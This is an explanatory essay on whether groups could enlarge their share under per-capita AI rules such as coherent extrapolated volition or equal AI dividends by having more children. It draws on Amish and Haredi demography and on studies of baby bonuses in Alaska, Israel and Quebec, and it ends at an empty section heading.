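# Birth rates and equal shares: whether groups could gain weight by having more children when an AI counts every person equally

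## Equal weight for every person, and why births could change the result

A per-capita rule gives each person counted the same weight in a decision or the same share of a resource. Examples are elections with one vote per adult and a government dividend paid equally to every resident. Some proposals for advanced artificial intelligence would extend the idea to systems far more capable than people. Every living person would count equally in deciding what the system does, or would receive an equal share of what it produces. As with older per-capita rules, a group that has more children than its neighbours would come to hold a larger part of the total. Whether anyone would have children for that reason is a separate and harder question. What a birth changes, and for whom, depends on what the rule divides, whom it counts and when it counts them.

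### Equal weight and equal shares

The best-known proposal for equal weight is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wanted to be. "Extrapolated" refers to the step from what someone asks for to what they would ask for with better information. Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in this sense, is for box B. "Coherent" refers to the part of these idealised wishes on which people agree. In the version on a later reference page, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would extrapolate the volitions of all currently existing humans with equal weight. That version is a target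 for a project's second advanced AI, after a first, more limited one has removed the immediate danger.

An equal share of output differs from an equal weight in CEV. If an AI system produces income or computing power and a rule divides it equally among everyone alive, each person can spend, save, sell or pass on their share. In CEV, the AI works out what each person would want and takes that into account, so people don't own their weight or cast it like a ballot. A parent can spend a child's income but can't answer for the child when the AI works out what the child would want.

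Equal division is not the only starting point that seems decent, either. A commenter on the Arbital page imagined becoming a well-meaning dictator of the world, and compared redistributing all resources equally among living people with doing nothing. The commenter expected people to object to both policies, with some justification, and doubted that having far more to divide would settle the disagreement. Abundance would satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the world at large, and those wishes compete for the same resources. If that is right, a great many people could be troubled by a shrinking share of the say over humanity's future, even if few might mind a shrinking share of a vast output.

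How much an extra person adds to a group's say depends on how the AI combines people's wishes. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Numbers still matter, since agreement grows stronger as more people join it and weaker as more people oppose it. But in Yudkowsky's proposal, ruling out one narrow set of futures takes less consensus than bringing one about, so a growing group would probably be able to block outcomes well before it could direct them.

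Other ways of combining people's wishes would reward group size differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a parliamentary model, in which delegates for different views bargain. In its original form, the fallback was to make one participant, picked at random, dictator, so each person added to a group would raise the chance that the dictator came from that group. A 2023 note on Arbital, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, credits Thomas Cederborg with observing how badly this could go. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and suppose hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. The other 99% would have to concede almost everything to avoid a 1% chance of hell. Yudkowsky accepted this as enough reason to reject the random-dictator fallback. The example also shows that, under a badly chosen rule, a small group could gain influence by growing while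 still very far from a majority.

### Why count the living

The first choice is whom to count, and the case on Arbital for counting living people is mostly political. It rests on the idea of a Schelling point, an option people can converge on without negotiating because it stands out from the rest. "Everyone now alive" is easy to define and includes everybody who could currently support the project, obstruct it or resent it. Alice has little hope of persuading Carol and Dennis that the AI should follow her wishes rather than Bob's, but a much better chance of persuading them that it should follow everyone's.

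The count excludes other mammals, intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe and the human dead, partly because none of them can protest or withdraw support. Animals and aliens might also have extrapolated wishes that no human could accept. The AI will still protect animals or consult the wishes of the dead if the living, on reflection, would want it to. If including these groups from the start were a mistake, the mistake would be permanent. The same reasoning seems to apply to people not yet born, because the living can care about them and the AI would act on that care.

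CEV as Arbital describes it counts very young children, although they can no more vote or protest than the dead can. The sensible reasons given are that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, that children will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that an age limit would complicate the boundary. In an ordinary election, a birth adds a vote after about eighteen years. Under CEV, a birth before the count adds a full person's weight at once, so a group could enlarge its total little more than nine months after its members decide to have children.

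The commenter who gave the dictator example did not think living people were such an obvious group to choose, and listed people with rival proposals. Alice wants equal weight for each living person. Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow current influence in the world. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count every human who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations.

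The joke in the list is that several of these people favour the rule that favours them. Evelyn's living children already count under Alice's rule, each as much as anyone else. Evelyn also wants weight for descendants who do not exist yet, which would make a family's expected growth count as well as its present size. The commenter suggested instead that, if the aim is to avoid conflict, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to break the agreement. Equal weight would give nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved a reason to break it, because it would cut their influence enormously. The commenter's rule would give little reward for births, as an infant has no power to wreck an agreement, but it would give up equality.

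### From a trillion copies to high birth rates

*Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a short story by Wei Dai posted on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, made the weakness in counting heads a topic of discussion. In 2045, a villain called Dr. Evil has lost the race to build machine intelligence, and his rivals will start CEV in a week. He can scan a brain and store it as software, and he reasons that CEV must count such an upload as human. He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, so he makes a trillion nearly identical copies of himself and compresses them to fit. He gives each copy a unique experience so that it will pass as a separate individual. The rest of humanity ends up with less than 1% of the weight. In the discussion below the story, Wei Dai wrote that the trick exploits two principles, giving people what they want and giving each individual equal weight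 when they want different things.

The second principle is not specific to software. One commenter pointed out that cultures that encourage high birth rates, for example, could crowd out the rest of humanity without intending to cheat. The commenter proposed extrapolating every human who could possibly exist, so that the number who actually exist would no longer matter. Wei Dai replied that an AI would then need a definition of "human" precise enough to pick out human minds from all possible minds. If the programmers chose a typical human mind as the standard, their choice would determine the outcome. If they used the average of existing people, the villain could still influence the outcome by copying himself to shift the average. A group could also shift the average by having children, though far more slowly.

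Another participant, Roko, argued that differential reproduction was already changing whose values prevail, citing an August 2008 US Census Bureau projection that the groups then classed as racial minorities would together form a majority of Americans by 2042. NancyLebovitz answered that these groups would not act as a single power bloc. This weakens the example, because members of a statistical category who want different things gain nothing in common when it grows. RobinZ traced the projection and found that it also combined births and deaths with migration. Migration matters a great deal to a national electorate, but under a rule that counts everyone on Earth, a person who moves between countries adds nothing to the world total and keeps the same weight.

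One commenter found it hard to see a difference between a group that has grown in the ordinary course of things and one that has grown on purpose. The commenter argued that if the programmers froze the count at an earlier year to keep Dr. Evil out, they would only be confirming the gains of groups that had multiplied before then, and that his increase would be no less legitimate than theirs. Gunnar_Zarncke replied that Dr. Evil acted intentionally, that society generally treats intended and unintended acts differently, and that deliberate changes in numbers should not count. Jiro objected that nobody applies this rule consistently, since Rome destroyed Carthage on purpose and no one proposes to add a few million missing Carthaginians to the total. Gunnar_Zarncke then narrowed the test to changes that people make in order to enlarge their share under CEV, which excludes Rome's destruction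 of Carthage.

The narrower test works for a trillion copies made in the week before the count, but it works badly for births. Parents have children out of affection, habit, faith and hope of support in old age. They may also want their community to flourish, without that being the reason for any particular child. An AI that could read motives might sort the cases, but it would then have to give some living children less weight because of their parents' motives, which is not equal weight for everyone. The effect on other groups is also the same whatever the motive.

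### Who gains from a birth

A birth can raise a group's combined share, but it does not raise any individual's share. Suppose a fixed sum is divided equally among the residents of two villages of 100 people each, so that each person receives 0.5%. If 20 children are then born in the first village and none in the second, each of the 220 people receives about 0.45%, including the new parents. The first village's combined share rises from 50% to about 54.5%, and the second's falls from 50% to about 45.5%.

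A group of *g* people in a population of *N* holds *g*/*N* of the total weight. After *b* births in that group and none elsewhere, it holds (*g* + *b*)/(*N* + *b*), a gain of *b*(*N* − *g*)/(*N*(*N* + *b*)). The gain is positive for any group smaller than the whole population. Each person's share falls from 1/*N* to 1/(*N* + *b*). In a population of eight billion, one more birth reduces each existing person's share by about one part in eight billion, which is too little to notice. The share of a household that grows from two people to three rises by about half, and almost all of that gain comes from strangers' shares.

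But the additional share belongs to the child. The birth benefits people who were already there only if something connects the child's share to their interests, and there seem to be three ways this could happen.

The most obvious is control of the child's share. If the rule pays everyone an equal income from birth, the parents will usually manage the infant's portion. They gain whatever is left after the cost of raising the child, for as long as the law lets them hold the money. This applies to shares of output but has no obvious counterpart in CEV, where the AI consults the child's own volition and a guardian has nothing to hold.

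Even if a group can't control a child, it can still gain weight if the child grows up to want what the group wants. This connection matters most for decisions, but the discussion of Dr. Evil shows that similar wants don't always add up. The user dclayh noticed that a trillion copies who each want to rule the world would cancel one another out, because each copy's wish to rule would be opposed by a trillion wishes not to be ruled by that copy. JoshuaZ replied that the danger remains if they all want *some* Dr. Evil to rule, or the world to end. Children are much less like their parents than copies are like their original, but the same distinction applies. Ten children who all want the same law, or the same religion to flourish, add to one another's weight and to their parents', whereas ten who each want the family farm are rivals.

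CEV complicates this further, because the AI would act on what people would want after learning more, not on what their upbringing taught them to ask for. Nobody can currently test how much of a group's outlook would survive that change. Blueberry suggested in the same discussion that a man who now wants to build a hell for unbelievers might want something else if he were better informed. Roko saw no reason in principle why people should agree after extrapolation, given how much they disagree before it. If differences between groups rest mainly on mistaken beliefs about facts, extrapolation would remove most of them and it would hardly matter which group had more children, but if the differences go deeper, the size of each group would still matter. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to model how people influence one another as they develop, rather than extrapolate each person in isolation, so an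 infant's family and community could still affect what the AI takes the infant to want.

The remaining way is for a majority to decide for everyone. A group that grows from 49% to 51% under majority rule gains far more than two percentage points of influence, and every member who shares the majority's view benefits, including those without children. Because the people who benefit are only partly the same as those who raise the children, a group's leaders have a stronger motive to encourage births than any one couple has to follow the advice. CEV differs from majority rule, as described above, but not enough to remove the worry. Arbital discusses a case in which 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would vote for a world where people could own artificial minds as slaves, with enough enthusiasm to override the minority.

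The suggested safeguard is a second extrapolation that covers only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much each contributed. It could accept or reject the result but not amend it. Having more children would not give a group more weight in this second extrapolation, so it could block an atrocity favored by a group that had become a majority through births. It would do little about a milder shift, because the contributors are to judge only whether the outcome is too horrible to allow.

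### One-off and rolling counts

The effect of births depends on when people are counted. A one-off count takes place on a set date, and its result is never revised. A rolling count repeats at intervals, so births and deaths keep changing each group's total.

CEV, at least at the outset, counts people only once, including everyone alive when the AI begins. Yudkowsky allowed for the initial procedure to rewrite or replace itself, so the people counted at the start might decide to admit later generations. Blueberry similarly proposed a deliberately narrow first round, perhaps limited to people born before 2005, whose extrapolated wishes would determine whom to add. Under either arrangement, later births count only if the first group chooses to count them. By contrast, an equal dividend paid every year to everyone then alive uses a rolling count, because each payment includes children born since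 the last one and excludes people who have died.

Gunnar_Zarncke illustrates the difference with an inheritance. Suppose a rich ancestor leaves an equal share to each living heir. Children born later can benefit only from their own parents' shares. If the estate instead goes into a trust for all present and future family members, every new child draws on the common fund, and the branch with the most children takes the most from it.

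The two kinds of count therefore create different incentives. With a one-off count, only births before the date enlarge a group's total, so the incentive to have more children is brief, and there is none if the date has passed by the time anyone hears of it. A group would need advance notice and the will to act on it, and even then it could add only about one year's children for each year of warning, whereas Dr. Evil needed a week. With a rolling count, a group could gain without planning to. The totals of groups whose birth rates differ for reasons unrelated to AI would diverge at every recount, and a group that did try to gain by having more children could take as many generations as it liked.

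## How fast a faster-growing group gains share

Under a rolling count, a group's share changes whenever the group grows faster or slower than everyone else. A faster-growing group gains share slowly while it is small, more quickly as it nears half the population, and slowly again once it is a large majority. A difference in birth rates that barely changes shares over ten years can therefore change them greatly over two centuries, if it lasts that long.

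### From growth rates to shares

Suppose a population consists of two groups with *A* and *B* members, which grow at steady yearly rates *a* and *b*. After *t* years they have *A*e^(*at*) and *B*e^(*bt*) members, so the ratio of the first group to the second is (*A*/*B*)e^((*a* − *b*)*t*). If *s* is the first group's share of the total, this ratio equals *s*/(1 − *s*), the group's odds. A share of 20%, for example, means odds of 1 to 4. The odds are therefore multiplied by e^((*a* − *b*)*t*) over *t* years. Because only the gap between the two rates matters, a group can gain share while its numbers fall, provided that everyone else's fall faster. The same formula applies to regions that share a parliament, such as India's states.

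A group that makes up 1% of a population and doubles every 20 years, while the rest stays constant, has about 1.4% of the total after 10 years and about 2.3% after 25. To reach half, its odds must rise from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes between six and seven doublings, or about 133 years. The table compares this group with one that starts at 1% but grows only one percentage point a year faster than the rest.

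| Years | Doubles every 20 years | Grows one point a year faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 25 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 24% | 2.7% |
| 133 | 50% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 91% | 6.9% |

At any moment the share rises by (*a* − *b*)*s*(1 − *s*) a year. For the group that doubles every 20 years, that is about 0.03 percentage points a year at the start and almost 0.9 when it holds half. If the world starts with eight billion people, the group would have to grow from 80 million members to nearly eight billion to reach half.

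### Children who leave

A group's growth depends on how many children its members have and how many of those children stay in the group. The usual measure of births is the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The retention rate is the fraction of children born into a group who remain in it as adults.

Suppose women in one group have six children each and women in the other have two. If half the children are girls and we ignore mortality, the first group triples each generation and the second stays the same size. If only a fraction *r* of the first group's children stay in it, each generation is 3*r* times as large as the last. The group therefore multiplies by about 2.5 if 85% stay and by 1.5 if half stay. If only a third stay, it stops growing, and its larger families no longer increase its share.

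That calculation ignores where the leavers go. If they all join the other group and have two children each, like its other members, the first group needs a higher retention rate to keep its share from falling. The break-even rate is (1 + 2*s*)/3, where *s* is the first group's current share. It is a third for a tiny group, half for a group with a quarter of the population, and two-thirds for a group with half. A group that keeps 85% of its children would level off at about 78% of the population instead of growing to include everyone. So losses that barely slow a small sect would slow one close to a majority much more.

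Intermarriage works in a similar way. If mixed couples have as many children as other couples and raise half of them in the group, intermarriage doesn't change the group's share, because each mixed couple includes only one of the group's members. The group gains share from intermarriage if these couples raise more than half of their children in it, and loses share if they raise fewer.

### The Amish and the Haredim

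The Amish are a Christian group in North America who restrict their use of modern technology. The Haredim are strictly Orthodox Jews, most of whom live in Israel. In both groups, families are large and most children stay in the community as adults. Researchers regularly publish estimates of both populations.

About 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, up 32% since 2017, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). The college attributes the growth to families with five or more children on average and a retention rate of 85% or more. Steven Nolt, who directs the college's centre for Amish studies, gave slightly higher figures in a report by the radio station WYSU (2024), saying that families have six or seven children and that nearly 90% of the children join the church.

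Nolt and the college both put the Amish doubling time at about 20 years. That fits the totals Holmes gives in *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*, which rose from 5,000 in 1900 to 177,910 in 2000, doubling about every 19 years. Recent growth has been slower. At the average pace since 2017, doubling would take about 22 years, and at the latest year's pace about 28. One year is too short to establish a trend, especially as the college pieces its estimates together from almanacs, directories and local informants.

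The method of counting can also change the estimated doubling time by several years. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, complained that writers often quote a doubling time without saying where it comes from, and that some estimates count church districts instead of people. The number of districts rose by 39% between 2017 and 2026, which gives a doubling time of about 19 years.

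Even at the traditional pace, the Amish would take a long time to gain much weight in a large population. In *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a review of predictions about religious birth rates, Juniewicz put them three to four doublings, or 60 to 80 years, away from 1% of the US population. Under a rule that counted everyone on Earth, they would start at about one person in 19,000 and need about 150 years to reach 1%, if the rest of the world stayed at eight billion.

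Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million Haredim in Israel, or 12.9% of the population. Haredi women have 6.2 children on average at current rates, against 2.3 for other Jewish women and 2.6 for Arab women. Births minus deaths add 3.85% a year to the Haredi population. About 13.5% of young Haredim leave, while 1.5% of young non-Haredi Jews join, and the net loss lowers growth by only about a tenth, to 3.45%.

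The rest of Israel, Arabs and non-Haredi Jews together, grows by about 1.7% a year, roughly 1.75 points more slowly than the Haredim. Under the formula, a gap of that size doubles the Haredi odds over 40 years from about 0.15 to 0.30, which is a share of 23%. Regev and Miletzky also project about 23% for 2065 if Haredi fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman, 21% if it averages 5.8, and 18% if it averages 5.

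Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, in its medium projection, put the Haredim at 32% of the population in 2065. The assumptions behind this figure and the 23% projection are quite close. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count 1.45 million Haredim, or 14.3% of the population, and put their growth at about 4.2% a year. Starting from that count, widening the growth gap by only about 0.8 points a year raises the projected share from 23% to 32%. Part of the difference comes from how Haredim are identified. Regev and Miletzky use an algorithm that infers who is Haredi from signs such as where people live and which schools serve them.

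Two institutes with different concerns have projected a smaller Haredi share than the official figure. Eli Paley, who founded the institute that published Regev and Miletzky's figures, complains in the preface that others use data to portray Haredim as a threat to Israel's future, so a sceptical reader might suspect his institute of preferring low projections. The other is the Israel Democracy Institute, which published Cahaner and Malach's report and wants to tie state support for Haredim to military service and work. Tercatin, in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, reports that its researchers expect 22% in 2050, while the bureau expects 24.4%.

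The bureau has also raised its forecast for 2059, from the 4.5 million Haredim it projected in 2012 to almost 5.3 million, according to Jewish News' *Charedim and Arabs set to dominate Israel population*. The American Interest's *Why Do Godders Have So Many Kids* (2011) cited a much higher projection, that Haredim would be a majority of Israeli Jews by 2050. At the growth rates that Regev and Miletzky give, this would take about 85 years from now. Juniewicz recalls an earlier fear that high Muslim birth rates would eventually end Israel's Jewish majority. Muslim fertility then fell steeply, while Jewish fertility rose slightly from its lowest point.

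A researcher interviewed in JNS's *The future of Israel's haredi population* does not believe that Haredim will become a majority in Israel, because more people leave the community than join it. That can't be the whole reason, since the 3.45% growth rate already accounts for people who leave. If birth and exit rates stayed the same, Haredim would eventually become a majority. A further fall in fertility could prevent this. Haredi fertility fell from 7.5 children in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023 on Cahaner and Malach's figures, while the share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 who are married fell from 46% to 36% in about a decade. Regev and Miletzky link the trend to housing costs and women's careers. Even so, 56% of Haredim are under 19, so the number of Haredi parents will keep rising for many years whatever happens to family size.

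### Whether large families last

Kaufmann (2010) made the best-known case that religious groups will keep gaining, in *Shall the religious inherit the Earth*. He argued that religious populations are growing because people who are more religious have more children, while observers in the West assume that these populations are declining. In a Wilson Center talk of the same title, he said that fundamentalists might reverse the spread of secularism within a century.

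Juniewicz checked the groups behind the prediction and found that most had done much worse than expected. Evangelical Protestants in the United States have lost ground, especially among the young. The birth rate of Hispanic Americans has fallen below replacement, the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keeps a population steady without migration. In his book, Kaufmann cited a projection that Mormon numbers would grow by 30% a decade, to 63 million in 2080. They grew by less than 20% between 2010 and 2020, and the number of children added to the church each year fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic. The only substantial exceptions were the Haredim, the Amish and some smaller groups related to the Amish.

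The longest test comes from France, where religious families have had more children than secular ones since the eighteenth century. France still became one of the more secular countries, because people left religion faster than births could replace them. Kaufmann has since adjusted his forecast, at least for the United States. In *It still looks like the religious will inherit the earth*, he expects the country to keep secularising for decades and then level off around the middle of the century.

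The economist Robin Hanson agrees that high birth rates alone are not enough. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, he argued that the likely winners are subcultures that are both fertile and insular enough to keep their young people from wanting to join the culture around them. He admitted that groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews lose many of their young, and that it was unclear whether they could keep growing. He was more confident in *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, where he expected one or more Amish-like cultures to take over the world by outbreeding everyone else.

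A reader objected that 300 million Amish could not all live in small rural communities in the United States, and that moving to cities would expose them to the culture they avoid. Juniewicz gives some evidence for this. Farmland is becoming harder for the Amish to afford, and the Amish groups that farm least also have the fewest children and keep the fewest as members. This is only a correlation, but it is a bad sign for Hanson's forecast. If the rest of the world stayed at eight billion people, the Amish would need about 14 more doublings to match it. The Haredim are less limited by the need for rural land, because most of those in Israel prefer big cities.

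Amish retention, by contrast, has risen. A commenter on Juniewicz's review cited Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran, who estimated that 10–15% of young Amish now leave, compared with 18–24% in the past. They suggest that the people least suited to Amish life keep leaving, and since the Amish marry within their faith and take in few converts, each generation inherits a stronger disposition to stay. But according to a reply to the comment, this process may favour conformity more than a wish for children. If Amish customs shifted towards smaller families, conformists would have fewer children too.

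A separate argument concerns how people inherit fertility, whatever group they belong to. The United Nations assumes that once birth rates have fallen in a country, they fluctuate around a long-term average. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) replaces that assumption with an equation biologists use for inherited traits. People from large families tend to have slightly more children than average, and they make up a larger share of people than large families do of all families. If half of all women have one child and half have three, the average woman has two children, but three-quarters of the children grow up in families of three, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children.

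Collins and Page assumed a generation of 30 years and set the heritability of fertility, the share of the variation between people that genes account for, at 0.3, in the middle of the estimates for modern populations. With the spread of family sizes they assumed, the average child's family is always one child larger than the average woman's, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation once a country's birth rate has stopped falling. In their projection, the world's total fertility rate at the end of the century is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and world population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. They acknowledge that cultural change could speed up or slow down the rise in fertility.

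Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, replied that inheritance does not guarantee growth. In their simplest model, a high-fertility group shrinks if its retention rate multiplied by the average number of daughters per woman is less than one. They also give an example in which children can switch between groups in either direction and the total population falls. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of their children also have larger families. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of their children switch to larger families.

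Under a per-capita rule, though, a group's weight depends on its share of the population, not on the population's total size. Over many generations, the high-fertility type in the same example settles at about three-quarters of a slowly shrinking population. The authors also note that, under a similar model, a population could shrink while its composition shifted towards the higher-fertility type. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who expects endless population growth, but a much weaker one to someone worried about shares.

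In their data, fertility fell in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, education and place of residence. In the United States, religious women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s, and so did non-religious women. When two groups' family sizes fall by the same percentage, the ratio between them stays the same, so the group with larger families keeps almost all of its advantage. Yet the share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, because people left religion. Among the Haredim, who keep most of their young, growth has slowed mainly because families have become smaller.

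In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson considered the two papers and doubted that inheritance would reverse the decline in births soon. He found it suspicious that such an effect had not appeared during the long declines of ancient empires or the past few centuries of falling fertility. A co-author of the inheritance study replied in the comments that anyone predicting a long decline must explain how culture can keep cancelling an effect that accumulates with every generation. Neither side has established how strong that effect is. Even if Collins and Page are right, the descendants of large families need not share a religion or a political aim, so a particular group would gain weight only if its children also stayed in the group.

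### Births before and after an AI count

Published forecasts for advanced AI range from the next few years to the middle of the century and beyond. A child born in 2026 would be about four in 2030 and about 24 in 2050. If the early forecasts are right, a one-off count would come before even one new generation could grow up. A count around 2050 would leave time for roughly one. The group in the worked example needed more than four generations to get from 1% to half.

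Juniewicz concluded that current birth rates do not matter if transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes the world, is only a decade or two away, since today's children will not have affected much by then. That is slightly too strong for a rule such as CEV, which would give a newborn full weight, but the gains in share would be small. In a population where everyone lives to 80 and births balance deaths, a group with a 1% share has one birth a year for every 80 members. If the group doubled its births for ten years while other groups' births stayed the same, it would grow by 12.5% and its share would rise to about 1.12%. After 25 years of doubled births, its share would be about 1.3%, not counting any children the extra children had. Surrogacy or artificial wombs might raise the limit on births.

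Existing differences in birth rates would not change population shares much either. At present growth rates, the Haredim would go from 12.9% of Israel's population to about 15% in ten years. There are around two million Haredim worldwide, and together with the Amish they make up about 0.03% of the world's population. If the two groups doubled every 20 years and everyone else's numbers stayed constant, they would take about a century to reach 1%.

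Under a rolling count, groups could keep gaining share after advanced AI arrives. If the rule lasted for another two centuries, a group that kept doubling every 20 years could go from 1% to more than 90%. Even if it grew only one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, it would reach half in about 460 years. No one can say which groups would keep up such a gap for so long. The Amish have done so for over a century, whereas religious families in France had more children for longer than that and still lost ground. But with many groups and enough time, whichever ones combined large families with high retention would gain share. Hanson forecasts an Amish-like future unless artificial general intelligence comes first, because his forecast assumes that human numbers still decide who runs the economy. A per-capita rule would keep human numbers important even after that, by giving each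 new person a share whether or not the economy needed them.

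## Whether a payment for each head leads people to have more children

Some groups would gain share under a rolling count without trying to, because their families are already larger. Others might gain if the extra share led their members to have more children. Governments have paid parents for births for decades, and Alaska has paid nearly every resident, babies included, since 1982. These payments show that money affects births somewhat, but they were all much smaller than an AI dividend might be.

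### Hardin's argument

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the classic argument for expecting people to have more children under such a scheme in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to everyone, where a herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought that parents in a welfare state were in a similar position. If families had only their own resources, poverty would limit their size, but if everyone born has an equal claim on a common stock, parents can have as many children as they like and other people will bear much of the cost. He asked what such a state should do about a family, religion, race or class that bred heavily "to secure its own aggrandizement", which is very close to the worry about per-capita rules.

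If *N* people share a pool *F* equally and *N* is large, one more birth brings the household almost exactly *F*/*N*, one full share, and costs each person outside it about *F*/*N*². If 100 million people share $1 trillion a year, a baby brings its household about $10,000 a year and costs each person outside it about a hundredth of a cent a year.

Unlike overgrazing the pasture, which destroys grass that everybody needs, dividing a fixed pool among more people destroys nothing. The complaint against the larger household is therefore that it has taken income from others, and this complaint would apply even if the pool were enormous.

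A child also costs far more than a cow, and people want children for other reasons. Let *c* be the value of the money and time parents spend on a child, *b* what the child is worth to them apart from any payment, and *p* the value of the part of the child's share that they control. Without the payment, they have the child if *b* is greater than *c*. With it, they have the child if *b* + *p* is greater than *c*. The payment changes the decision only for couples for whom *b* falls short of *c* by less than *p*. Hardin's argument gives the direction of the incentive, but the size of the response depends on how many couples are that close to having another child.

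Broad trends since 1968 have contradicted him. The world's total fertility rate has fallen from about five to a little over two, and most countries with generous welfare states have too few births to replace their populations. Something has outweighed the incentive he described. But births might have fallen further without the payments, and economists have tried to find out by studying places where the payments changed.

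### Alaska, Israel and Quebec

Alaska comes closest to a per-capita rule for income. The state invests part of its oil revenue in the Permanent Fund and pays an equal dividend each year to almost every resident. Recent dividends have ranged from about $1,000 to $3,300. Parents apply for their children, so a larger family collects more.

*Economic incentives surrounding fertility* (Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly, 2024) compared births in Alaska with births in a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted combination of other states that resembled it before the dividend began. *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility* (Cowan and Douds) used differences in the amount paid over time. According to Singh's comparison of the two studies, both found that births rose among women aged 20 and over but not among teenagers.

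Cowan and Douds put the increase at about 8%. According to the study's abstract, the yearly birth rate would be 86.53 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 with two average dividends, up from 80.03 with two of the smallest. The effect was largest for first births and stronger among disadvantaged groups, and the dividend did not change the abortion rate. Both studies cover only Alaska, which has an unusual economy, so anything else that affected births there at the same time could distort the result. Adults receive the dividend too, so a couple might have a child because they can now afford one, not because the child will bring in another dividend.

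Israel's child allowances make it easier to tell these motives apart, because the payment for the next child changed by different amounts for different families. In 2002 a fifth child brought in about 850 shekels a month, several times as much as a first. A reform cut the allowance to 144 shekels for any child born from June 2003. *Financial Incentives and Fertility* (Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov, 2013) used data on more than 300,000 women from 1999 to 2005 to estimate how births respond to the cost of one more child after the allowance. Births rose when that cost fell, by an amount the paper describes as economically meaningful. Extra income on its own had only a small effect, negative for poorer families and positive for richer ones.

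In their 2007 working paper on the same question, they estimated that the average allowance for a further child raised fertility by 7.8%. They found an effect in every religious group, including the ultra-Orthodox, whose teachings discourage family planning. The 2003 cut in the allowance may be part of the reason ultra-Orthodox families have become smaller.

From 1988 to 1997, Quebec paid parents a bonus for each birth. The bonus for a third or later child peaked at C$8,000. Milligan (2002), in *Subsidizing the Stork*, estimated the effect by comparing births in Quebec with births elsewhere in Canada, before and after the bonus began. In the 2005 published version, he attributed a 12% rise in fertility to the bonus.

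If a bonus raises births by 12%, 100 of every 112 payments go to parents who would have had the child anyway, so each additional child costs the government more than nine average bonuses. In *Québec's Baby Bonus* (2002), Milligan put the cost at over $15,000 per additional child and warned that even a policy with a strong effect can be expensive for what it achieves. This cost would matter more to a government than to a group trying to enlarge its share, because under a per-capita rule the common pool pays for every child, whether or not the payment influenced the birth.

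### Earlier births and additional births

The birth rate can rise because people are having more children over their lives or because they are having the same number sooner. If a payment persuades many couples to have a child at 28 instead of 30, births go up for about two years and then fall back, and the couples end up with no more children than they would have had anyway.

The Alaskan estimate covers births one and two years after a payment, and the strongest response came from women having their first child. Many of them might have become mothers only a little earlier than they otherwise would have. In a later analysis of Quebec's bonus, Kim concluded that it had little permanent effect. Parent and Wang similarly found that Canada's family allowance reform in the 1970s raised births in the short run without changing how many children women eventually had. The Israeli result is less likely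 to be only a change in timing, because Cohen and colleagues found that older women responded too, and a woman near the end of her childbearing years who decides against another child is unlikely to have it later. They inferred that part of the effect was a change in the total number of children.

Births that parents merely bring forward still matter under some counting rules. A one-off count treats a child born just before the date like an additional child, even if the parents would otherwise have had that child a year later. A deadline can affect births, as it did in Spain, which introduced a universal child benefit in 2007 and ended it in 2010. *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women* (Simanainen, 2025) describes research by González and Trommlerová, who found that births rose by 3% when the benefit began and fell by 6% when it ended. Births also rose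 briefly after the government announced the end of the benefit and before it took effect, because fewer women had abortions. So a deadline less than nine months away can still change the number of births, because some people are already pregnant.

Under a rolling count, having children earlier helps a group only if its members keep doing it. Suppose the average age of parents in a stable population falls from 30 to 28 and stays there, with family size unchanged. The population eventually settles about 7% higher, because more generations are alive at once. A single burst of early births, followed by a lull, would have almost no lasting effect.

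### Income without a share for the child

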